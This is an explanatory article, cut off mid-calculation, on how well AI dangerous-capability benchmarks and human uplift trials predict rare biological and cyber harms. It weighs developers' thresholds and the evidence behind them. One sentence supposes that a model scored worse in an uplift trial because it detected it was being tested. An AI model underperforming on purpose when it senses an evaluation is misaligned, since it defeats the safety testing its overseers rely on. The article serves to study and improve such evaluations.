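# How well benchmark scores predict rare, high-stakes uplift from AI models

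## Benchmarks, uplift and capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on a subject that someone could use to cause serious harm, and it is scored the same way for every AI model. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the subjects are mostly biology, chemistry and computer security. Developers run these benchmarks before they release a model and use the scores to help decide which requests to block, how tightly to guard the model's files against theft and, in the extreme case, whether to stop building the model.

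Developers have very large harms in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs the company's decisions about such harms, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. No one can run a test for that outcome, so evaluators measure something easier and hope that it predicts the outcome. Their tests need predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts a separately measured outcome. OpenAI tracks a type of danger only if it can find or build tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". How well existing tests meet that condition is still disputed.

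### Three biology benchmarks

Biology has the longest record of such testing. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked for published biological-risk tests from eight AI companies and found none from four. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, half at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Three question sets appeared most often.

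SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks models to work out what went wrong in virology lab work, often with the help of an image. SecureBio aimed for practical questions whose answers can't be found on the internet. Many rely on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn through practice. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, so a model could score 45%, about twice the experts' average, and still get most of the questions wrong.

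A "VCT score" can also come from either of two versions of the test. The full version has 279 questions, but 172 of them need images, so text-only models take just the other 107. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the language model Beam, gives an expert score of 21.1% on that subset. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so Beam's developers treat a high score as a sign of risk-relevant knowledge but draw no conclusion from it about whether the model could help someone carry out a biological attack from beginning to end.

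FutureHouse, a research organisation, built LAB-Bench to test whether a model could be a useful assistant in a biology laboratory, rather than to measure danger. The questions are multiple choice. For risk testing, AI companies use the ones on faulty protocols, biological sequences, planning cloning experiments and reading scientific figures. For the protocol questions, the writers introduced a mistake into a published procedure and asked what had gone wrong. Ho and Berg reasonably object that this is a poor measure of risk because a real attacker could look up the correct version.

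Models have since passed the human level on the cloning questions, though *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) repeats the original paper's caution about how the human level was measured. *LABBench2* is a rebuilt version of the benchmark that keeps the same broad families of tasks but replaces multiple choice with open answers. In many cases the model must also find a paper or open a file, where the old version supplied the relevant piece. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to the more realistic framing, but some of it must come from harder material, since they also chose longer and more complex protocols. Even so, a model's score on the older version was a poor guide to how it would do at nearly the same work in a less convenient form.

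The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the benchmark closest to weapons in subject, but its multiple-choice format is the least like laboratory work. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, spent more than $200,000 assembling 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, written by academics and technical consultants. Blind guessing earns 25%. The team could not publish truly dangerous questions, so it tested knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind, leads up to it or forms part of it. It also wanted to give researchers a target for "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a trained model.

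Li and colleagues checked whether their proxy works. During the writing, they had removed 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two openly available models scored about as well on these withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is evidence of predictive validity, but it shows only that one quiz predicts another. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions read like a science quiz, and judged VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it targets practical know-how.

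Ho and Berg found that on most multiple-choice biology benchmarks of this type, models went from scoring mostly below the expert baseline in early 2023 to clearly above it by mid-2025. By then, WMDP and LAB-Bench were close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a benchmark to distinguish between them.

Li and colleagues point out that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the long sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Evaluators use the term "rule-out" for concluding from a low score that a danger is absent, and "rule-in" for concluding from a high score that it is present. The benchmarks were always better suited to rule-out, but evaluators can no longer use them that way for the leading models once all of those models score high.

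### What uplift means

A model's knowledge matters here only if it changes what people can do. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than a similar person can do without it. If a share $p_1$ of people succeed at a task with the model and a share $p_0$ succeed without it, two common measures of uplift are the risk ratio, $p_1/p_0$, and the difference in percentage points, $p_1 - p_0$.

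Relative and absolute uplift can leave opposite impressions. In an invented example, 1% of novices finish a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 4% finish it with the internet and a model. The success rate has quadrupled, but it has risen by only three percentage points, and 96% of novices still fail. The practical effect depends on how many people try, because the expected number of extra successes in $N$ attempts is $N(p_1 - p_0)$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates without and with the model. In this example, that is 300 extra successes in 10,000 attempts, or 0.3 in ten.

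The ratio also cannot exceed $1/p_0$, because nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time, so a high baseline leaves it little room to grow. Ho and Berg found this problem in Anthropic's published account of a 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set one of its thresholds for concern at a fivefold gain and reported an internet-only baseline of 25%, so reaching the threshold would require a score of 125%. That could make sense if the scale ran past 100, but Anthropic did not publish the range.

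An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows the control condition, meaning what the comparison group may use. This is usually the internet without AI. Suppose the comparison group in the invented case could also use last year's model, and 3% of them finished the task. The new model still brings people to 4%, but the risk ratio is now 1.33 and the difference is one percentage point. Five successive increases by that ratio would each be easy to dismiss, but together they would multiply the original success rate by more than four.

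The definition of uplift also specifies "the same kind of person," so a model has no single uplift figure. Information that greatly improves a beginner's chances may add nothing for a professional who already knew it, and a professional may gain a lot from an answer that a beginner could not use.

### From a score to harm

Between a benchmark result and a catastrophe there are several steps:

model score → user performance → completed task → attempted attack → harm

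A benchmark measures only the model's score. Everything to the right of the score has to be inferred, and the inference at each arrow can fail for different reasons.

In a benchmark the model receives a complete, well-posed question, but a user has to know what to ask, describe the situation accurately and notice when the answer is wrong. Trials with human participants can measure how far a model's score carries over to users' performance. In many of these trials, though, participants only hand in written plans or answers and never touch any equipment.

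Completing the task depends on manual skill and facilities. Part of tacit knowledge is manual skill learned by doing, which neither a multiple-choice test nor a written trial can measure. Well-equipped virology laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but do not treat them as decisive. They note that expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. Trials in real laboratories can observe a completed task, but their results can be distorted in both directions. Participants get equipment that an attacker would have to find, and the stand-in task may be too easy, so a trial may overstate an attacker's chance of success. It may also understate that chance, because participants have less time and less reason to persist than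 a determined group would.

A completed task is only one part of an attack. Li and colleagues divide the making of a biological weapon into forming the idea, designing the agent, building it, testing it, learning from the failures and releasing it, with the middle stages repeated as needed. A model could also influence someone's decision to begin, for instance by persuading them that the project is feasible when they would otherwise have given up. Li and colleagues list more frequent attempts among the dangers. An uplift trial cannot detect an increase in attempts, because the experimenters set the number themselves when they recruit participants and assign the task.

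A low score also doesn't rule out every route to harm. Li and colleagues observe that the specialised tests developers run in private cover only a few routes, so a model that fails them may still help someone cause harm by a route that nobody tested.

### Why the outcomes are missing

Researchers can check the predictive validity of most tests against results. A university, for example, can compare entrance scores with later grades. This is close to impossible for mass-casualty attacks, because few people attempt them and fewer still get far. Here, "rare, high-stakes" describes events that almost never happen but would be disastrous if they happened even once.

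Suppose ten groups attempt an attack over a decade, each with a 1% chance of success. The probability that none succeeds is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. If a model raises each group's chance to 4%, the probability that none succeeds is still about 66%. A decade without a successful attack is the most likely result in both cases, so it would be hard to tell from that record whether the model had raised the risk.

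*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with industries such as aviation, where safety practices developed gradually as people learned from accidents. That kind of learning is not possible when harms are global or irreversible. OpenAI concedes that some of its safeguards may have to address harms "that have never been realized".

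### The thresholds

Developers define the danger they are trying to forecast through capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. The thresholds below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, and from OpenAI's framework of April 2025. Anthropic has two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It treats its model Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

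| Threshold | What the model can do | Compared with | Defined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated | Uplift |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Substitute for scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team can design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Uplift |
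| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Uplift |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, connected to equipment, produce a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved | Not stated | Uplift in the expert's case, ability in the automated one |
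| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Not stated | Ability |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Not stated | Ability |

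CB-2 is the most carefully specified of these. In footnotes, Anthropic describes the team as having millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes, puts the number of specialists in the hundreds, and sets the scale of harm at COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to match more closely the scenario it fears. The dated comparisons in CB-2 and in OpenAI's High biological threshold stop the baseline from rising with each new model. Otherwise, a series of small increases could hide a large total increase.

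OpenAI may soon change its wording. It kept the framework in place in 2026 when it issued its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI repeated the Critical cyber threshold and said it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would meet it. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). An OpenAI post on 1 September used the two Critical cyber conditions unchanged.

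The distinction between ability and uplift thresholds, shown in the last column of the table, affects how each can be tested. An evaluator can test an ability threshold fairly directly by giving the model a realistic target and watching what happens. An uplift threshold compares people who have the model with people who don't, and questions put to a model don't measure how either group performs. Benchmarks are therefore least able to show whether a model has crossed the biological thresholds, for which the best-known benchmarks are quizzes.

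Defining a threshold by ability also has drawbacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, objects that the High cyber threshold requires automation, when a model might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it could replace them. The critique also says that OpenAI does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to meet the High biological threshold. This distinction is especially important for rare harms. A trial of ordinary size would not detect a model that enabled one novice in ten thousand to succeed, but across a large enough population that model could still be the greater concern.

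Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave similar room for interpretation elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers, including Google DeepMind and Amazon, and all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

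## How a benchmark score becomes a threshold decision

Developers mostly define their biological thresholds by what people could do with a model, but their cheapest evidence is a list of test scores. Getting from the scores to the threshold takes an argument, which they seldom write out in full. It usually has this form:

1. The model matches or beats experts on the test.
2. The test measures help that a user would receive.
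3. That help is what the user lacks.
4. So the model may have crossed the threshold.

The second and third lines are claims about people, and the conclusion also depends on the wording of the threshold.

### Objections and replies

A model can beat experts without a high score, since the experts who took VCT averaged only 22.1%. Question format also affects models' scores. Ho and Berg note that models do worse when they must pick every correct option than when they choose one answer or write their own. Grading can add noise too. Anthropic had outside experts mark its models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons, and described the test as having "low scoring reliability". These problems matter less when the gap between models and experts is wide. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts leading VCT scores at around 52%, more than twice the experts'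 average, and a better-run baseline would probably not close that gap.

It is harder to establish whether a model's score measures how much it helps a user. One way to check is to give novices the benchmark with and without a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with a model. (The study's headline figure of 4.16 times looks like an odds ratio; the ratio of the two success rates is nearer 3.5.) On many of the tests, novices with a model came close to the models working alone, or passed them. This is good evidence that a model's score can carry over to its users, though only as measured by a test. The carry-over is not automatic, since novices scored lower with a model (0.534) than without one (0.582) on a set of long-form virology tasks.

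The third step drew the most criticism in the early debate. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that gathering information is only an early stage of a biological attack, and that the internet already supplies much of that information. They knew of no study linking better access to information with success at the later stages.

Some arithmetic makes this objection more precise. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of stages, so that the probability of success is

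$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k,$$

where each $p_i$ is the chance of completing a stage given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. A model that helps only with the first stage multiplies $P$ by the same factor as $p_1$, and that factor can't exceed $1/p_1$. Suppose the internet already gives a would-be attacker an 80% chance of producing a sound plan. A perfect adviser on planning could then raise the overall chance by only a quarter. If the chance of a sound plan was 10%, the adviser could raise the overall chance tenfold, but that might mean going from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. What the user "lacks" is therefore whatever keeps the low-probability stages low. At present, Anterola and colleagues think, this is mostly access to materials and hands-on skill.

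A laboratory trial gives the objection some support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants who used the models more did not do better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Anterola and colleagues have two replies. First, some stages can be completed in more than one way, so a chain that counts only one route understates the danger. If the routes are independent, the chance of completing a stage is $1 - \prod_r (1 - p_r)$, where $p_r$ is the chance of success by route $r$, so two routes at 10% each give 19%. Second, design software and automated laboratories are turning some of the practical barriers into informational ones, which a model can help with. Anterola and colleagues therefore regard the physical bottleneck as temporary and think someone has to keep checking whether it still holds.

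Even if all three premises hold, the threshold may be too vague to apply. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed CB-1. It also wrote that "many models already" gave significant help on a literal reading of CB-2, as worded before the May revision, but that this reading did not cover the risk Anthropic was concerned about.

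A vague threshold can still guide action if the policy specifies what to do in case of doubt. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. Under that rule, a score could lead to stronger safeguards without showing that a model was dangerous, as long as it made it hard to show that the model was safe.

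### Rule-out, rule-in and saturation

Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, meant to show that a model falls below a threshold. Its rule-in tests set a higher bar and require consistent performance. Anthropic says they are much harder to carry out because they typically involve trials with people.

A low score can rule out uplift more reliably than a high score can establish it, because ruling it out requires fewer assumptions. If the test is easier than the real task and measures a skill the task requires, a model that fails the test can't be much help with the task. The evaluator must be sure that the skill really is necessary and that the test elicited the model's best performance, but doesn't have to show that the test resembles an attack or that users could act on the answers. Establishing uplift from a high score depends on all the assumptions about users.

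An invented example shows how lopsided this can be. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Of dangerous models, 95% would score high on the test, but so would 60% of harmless ones, because the test is fairly easy. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with a high score is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 28\%,$$

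while after a low score it is about 3%. So the low score is very informative and the high score barely changes the estimate. Now suppose models improve until 95% of the harmless ones score high as well. A high score then leaves the estimate at exactly 20%, where it started. This is what saturation does to a rule-out test.

A benchmark can stop being useful for ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold long before models approach full marks. In May 2025 Anthropic called VCT saturated because an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already scored above the experts' average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time, from OpenAI's o3, was 43.8%, and flawed questions could not plausibly account for all the missing marks.

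Much of this disagreement is about the word "saturated". VCT could still separate models a year later. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for its model Mythos Preview, reports 57.4% for that model and 48.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had set its rule-out line at 22.1%, and a score above that line could no longer rule out the capability of concern. Anthropic used "saturated" in the same sense elsewhere in the document, calling a programming task "saturated and no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation" once its models had crossed the line for that task.

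Ho and Berg's June 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI shows how exposed developers were to this problem. Benchmarks made up four of the ten evaluations reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These lists are so short that adding or removing one test would change the shares noticeably. Of the developers that published biological-risk tests, only Anthropic attached clear risk limits to individual tests. Outsiders could rarely tell how one company's model would do on another's private tests, so they had little basis for comparing models except the saturated public benchmarks.

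### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. ASL-3 corresponded to a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a forerunner of CB-1. For this threshold, Anthropic compared the help a model gave people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with the help available from 2023 tools.

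A written trial came closest to measuring uplift. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, users of the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and users of Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every plan contained critical failures.

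Anthropic set that trial beside several tests of the models alone:

| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Rule-out below 0.50, rule-in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Rule-out below 0.50, rule-in above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
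| VCT | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

Opus 4 crossed the limit in only two rows: VCT, which earlier models had already passed, and the first virology task, where the score came from the best of five attempts. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the questions about biological weapons. Its 2.53 in the uplift trial was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

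Sonnet 4 did not fall below the rule-out line on either virology task, yet Anthropic kept it under the older, weaker safeguards. So no formula turned these scores into a decision. Anthropic also relied on Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models for three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but also made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. For Sonnet 4 they reported only some improvement.

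The trial was too small to provide strong evidence. Anthropic gave margins of 13 percentage points on both the 25% and the 63%. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 times (76% against 12%), a range that includes both of Anthropic's limits.

Ho and Berg were puzzled by the upper limit, because five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. Anthropic also expressed the limit as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which Ho and Berg tentatively read as the gain divided by the assisted score. On that reading the two forms are equivalent, because $(5-1)/5 = 0.8$, so the second form doesn't resolve the puzzle. If the scale stops at 100%, no model could have reached the upper limit. The trial could then help show that a model had not crossed the threshold, or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model had crossed it.

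Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and an attacker's persistence. It said it had kept a similar limit anyway to be conservative. It was also unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the world, and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

Anthropic made part of the decision before it had the scores. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put the new protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before the protections were required, and it expected to improve them by using them. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that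 the new model performed qualitatively differently from any they had seen.

Anthropic described its use of ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional". It had not determined that the model required them, and it reserved the right to return to the older safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Ho and Berg thought the evidence was weak because it made the danger plausible without establishing it, and they considered the decision largely justified for the same reason. Later in 2025, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as meeting its High biological threshold, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model did.

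Whether or not the alarm was false, the decision was made because nobody could show that the model was safe, not because anyone knew that high scores predict harm.

### Four kinds of validity

Designers of psychological tests have long had terms for the gap between a score and what it is supposed to show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies these terms to language models.

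Construct validity, the broadest of the four, is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Here, that is how much the model would help someone making a weapon. The other three each affect construct validity.

Content validity is the extent to which a test's tasks represent all the important parts of what the test is meant to measure. VCT covers troubleshooting in virology and leaves out nearly all the steps before and after it. Anterola and colleagues find that biological tests in general are similarly narrow, mostly covering planning and part of the design work.

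Ecological validity is how realistic a test is, so a trial in a working laboratory has more of it than a multiple-choice quiz. Predictive validity is how well the test's score predicts a separately measured outcome.

Realism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a test to predict uplift. A quiz could predict uplift well if the same general ability made a model good at both quizzes and advising people, while a realistic trial could predict it badly if it had only ten participants. Knowing that a benchmark looks artificial, or that experts wrote its questions, therefore isn't enough to tell whether it predicts uplift. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) classifies prediction as a form of criterion validity, which requires comparing scores with an outside measure.

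A consistent score is not enough to justify a threshold decision, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of what it should cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

Evidence that benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure is patchy, including for benchmarks unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

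Human trials can have the same faults. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that an outcome measure may cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier, or that AI may raise scores through fluent or wordy writing. Both could happen when participants submit written plans. Language models are very good at producing documents that look complete, and a grader may give such a plan a higher score even if it is no more likely to work.

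### How few scores come with a measured uplift

To test directly whether benchmark scores predict uplift, evaluators would need both measurements for several models of differing ability. The uplift figures would have to come from trials with the same design, control condition and grading, and with similar participants. Evaluators could then estimate the relationship between score and uplift using some of the models and check how well it predicts uplift for the others.

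Few models have public results from both a benchmark and a human uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and listed a trial only for Anthropic. A year later, Anterola and colleagues collected results for seven models. Only two of these have both an approximate VCT score and an uplift ratio: Claude Opus 4 (about 35% and 1.82 times) and Claude Opus 4.5 (about 38% and 1.97 times). Any two points fit a straight line, so these results can't test whether VCT scores predict uplift.

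The 1.82 and the 2.53 are not comparable, although both are for the same model. The 2.53 comes from the written trial, while the 1.82 comes from what Anterola and colleagues describe as expert trials scored on laboratory protocols. They also list GPT-4o beside a trial by the research organisation RAND that found no significant uplift. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, before GPT-4o came out in 2024.

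Anthropic's May 2025 results allow a cruder check, which is whether a benchmark ranks models in the same order as an uplift trial. In the written trial, uplift rose from Sonnet 3.7 (1.53 times) to Sonnet 4 (1.70) to Opus 4 (2.53). The first long-form virology task ranked the three models in the same order. VCT did not, since Sonnet 4 scored below Sonnet 3.7, and the three models scored almost the same on the questions about biological weapons. These results are only weak evidence that long tasks predict uplift better than quizzes do, because with three models a test has a one-in-six chance of producing the right order by luck, and Anthropic ran the Sonnet 3.7 trial in an earlier round of testing.

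The pattern is less consistent among later models. Opus 4.6 scored higher on VCT than Opus 4.5, but *RSP Evaluations* reports that people using it had more critical failures per plan (6.6, against 5.6 with Opus 4.5). With Mythos Preview, the score rose again and failures fell to 4.3. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small and that the worse result with Opus 4.6 may be noise. A model might also have underperformed if it detected that the trial was a test.

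*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray and colleagues, explains that uplift studies take a lot of resources and that each one describes a single model, which soon becomes obsolete. This is why there are so few of them. Benchmarks take few resources and work on every model, so developers rely on them instead. But without more uplift studies, nobody can find out how far to trust the benchmarks.

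### Two proposals from 2026

Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that apply to all developers and that outsiders can audit. They define risk as expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability of success and the harm from each success. They need indicators to estimate how a model changes those quantities, and they judge candidate indicators by three criteria from Murray and colleagues. An indicator should be unsaturated, so that it still distinguishes between models, it should be accepted by the research community as a meaningful measure, and its tasks should be relevant to the risk.

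Based on these criteria, they use VCT as their main indicator of tacit knowledge. They drop a set of long-form questions on biological threats because models have saturated it. Trials with experts are the most relevant to the risk, but they are not standardised and outsiders cannot repeat them. No biological test is unsaturated, widely accepted and broad enough to cover a whole attack. They think a simulated network comes close to meeting these requirements for cyberattacks.

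One proposed biological threshold cannot be applied yet. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would be met if at least a tenth of the simulation runs gave an uplift above a preset limit, such as a doubling, and the uplift came at the stages that now hold attackers back. An expert-level VCT score would be necessary but not sufficient, since leading models already have one.

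This is a sensible use of a saturated line, but none of the three criteria covers whether an indicator has ever predicted anything. Murray and colleagues gauge community acceptance partly by citations and by presence on influential leaderboards, which measure popularity. In place of evidence about prediction, they use expert judgement, asking specialists how likely a given step of an attack would be if a particular benchmark task were the hardest a model could reliably solve. As a check, they altered three of the twelve estimates they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. That is mildly encouraging for computer security, where experts know a long record of incidents. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that in biology there are no outcomes against which to check the estimates.

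Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, standardise the trial instead of using a benchmark. Their Threshold Exceedance framework sets in advance who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack a plan must cover, and how large an effect must be to count. It also distinguishes two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the improvement when people write a plan from scratch with a model. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when they use a model to revise a plan they wrote without one.

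They tested the framework on an unreleased model with 527 usable participant teams. One group planned without the model, then revised with it on a second day. Another never used the model, and a third had it from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The model's instruction reached expert level in 69% of chemical cases and 19% of biological ones, yet only radiological plans showed "material uplift". Amazon then added safeguards in that area and reported that the model no longer exceeded the limits. In the chemical and biological cases, the model often gave expert-level instruction without making its users' plans materially better, so expert performance did not establish uplift.

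That conclusion depends on what "material" means. Developers' policies generally give no number, and Stelling and colleagues criticised this vagueness across the industry. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as a relative increase in what an adversary can do, compared with public tools. Their definition gives no number either, but their scoring rule requires an improvement on at least one measure that is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and equal to at least 10% of that measure's range. The same rule applies to generative and revisionist uplift.

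Stating the rule is an advance because others can now argue with it. One objection is that 10% of the range is an absolute amount, although the definition refers to a relative increase. If a plan's estimated chance of causing mass casualties rose sixfold, from 1% to 6%, the change would still be immaterial under the rule. Requiring both kinds of uplift can also miss a model that is very good at providing one of them, and in at least one area Gupta and colleagues found significant effects in opposite directions.

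The design also has a flaw that could instead overstate the uplift. The participants who never had the model did not return on the second day, so nobody revised a plan without it. Some of the revisionist uplift may come from four more hours of work.

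## What trials with novices found

Participants in Anthropic's trial, Gupta and colleagues' trial and the early public trials handed in written plans. In 2024 both RAND and OpenAI reported that people who planned with a language model did not do significantly better than people who had only the internet. None of these trials could show whether participants could carry out their plans, which researchers can learn only by having novices try the work in a laboratory.

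*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tried a common procedure with harmless bacteria. None had laboratory experience. Five had the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's model o1. On the first attempt, one person in the control group and three in the AI group finished. The paper gives totals of three and four after a second attempt, although the control group's successes listed in the text add up to only two. Groups of five are too small to show much either way, and staff helped anyone who got stuck.

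The pilot's observations are more informative than its counts. In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, and its answers often included instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed the work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that trials like theirs should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail how people use the model. They also recommended tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, to leave room for improvement. The next trial did aim for statistical significance, but its main task turned out to be nearly as hard as they had recommended, so the trial lost most of its power to detect an effect.

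### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory, from late June to late August 2025. It reported the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most participants were undergraduates and about half were in biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design.

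The participants worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Together the tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the "core" tasks.

Active Site gave participants goals but almost no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

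The control group could use the internet with all known AI tools blocked, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The group also got GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to groups.

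Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people judging their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. The investigators and statisticians also did not know who was in which group until they had fixed their analysis plan. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one.

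### Four successes against five

The team had chosen its main outcome in advance: the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 people did so, and in the control group 5 of 76. The risk ratio is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} = \frac{0.0519}{0.0658} \approx 0.79,$$

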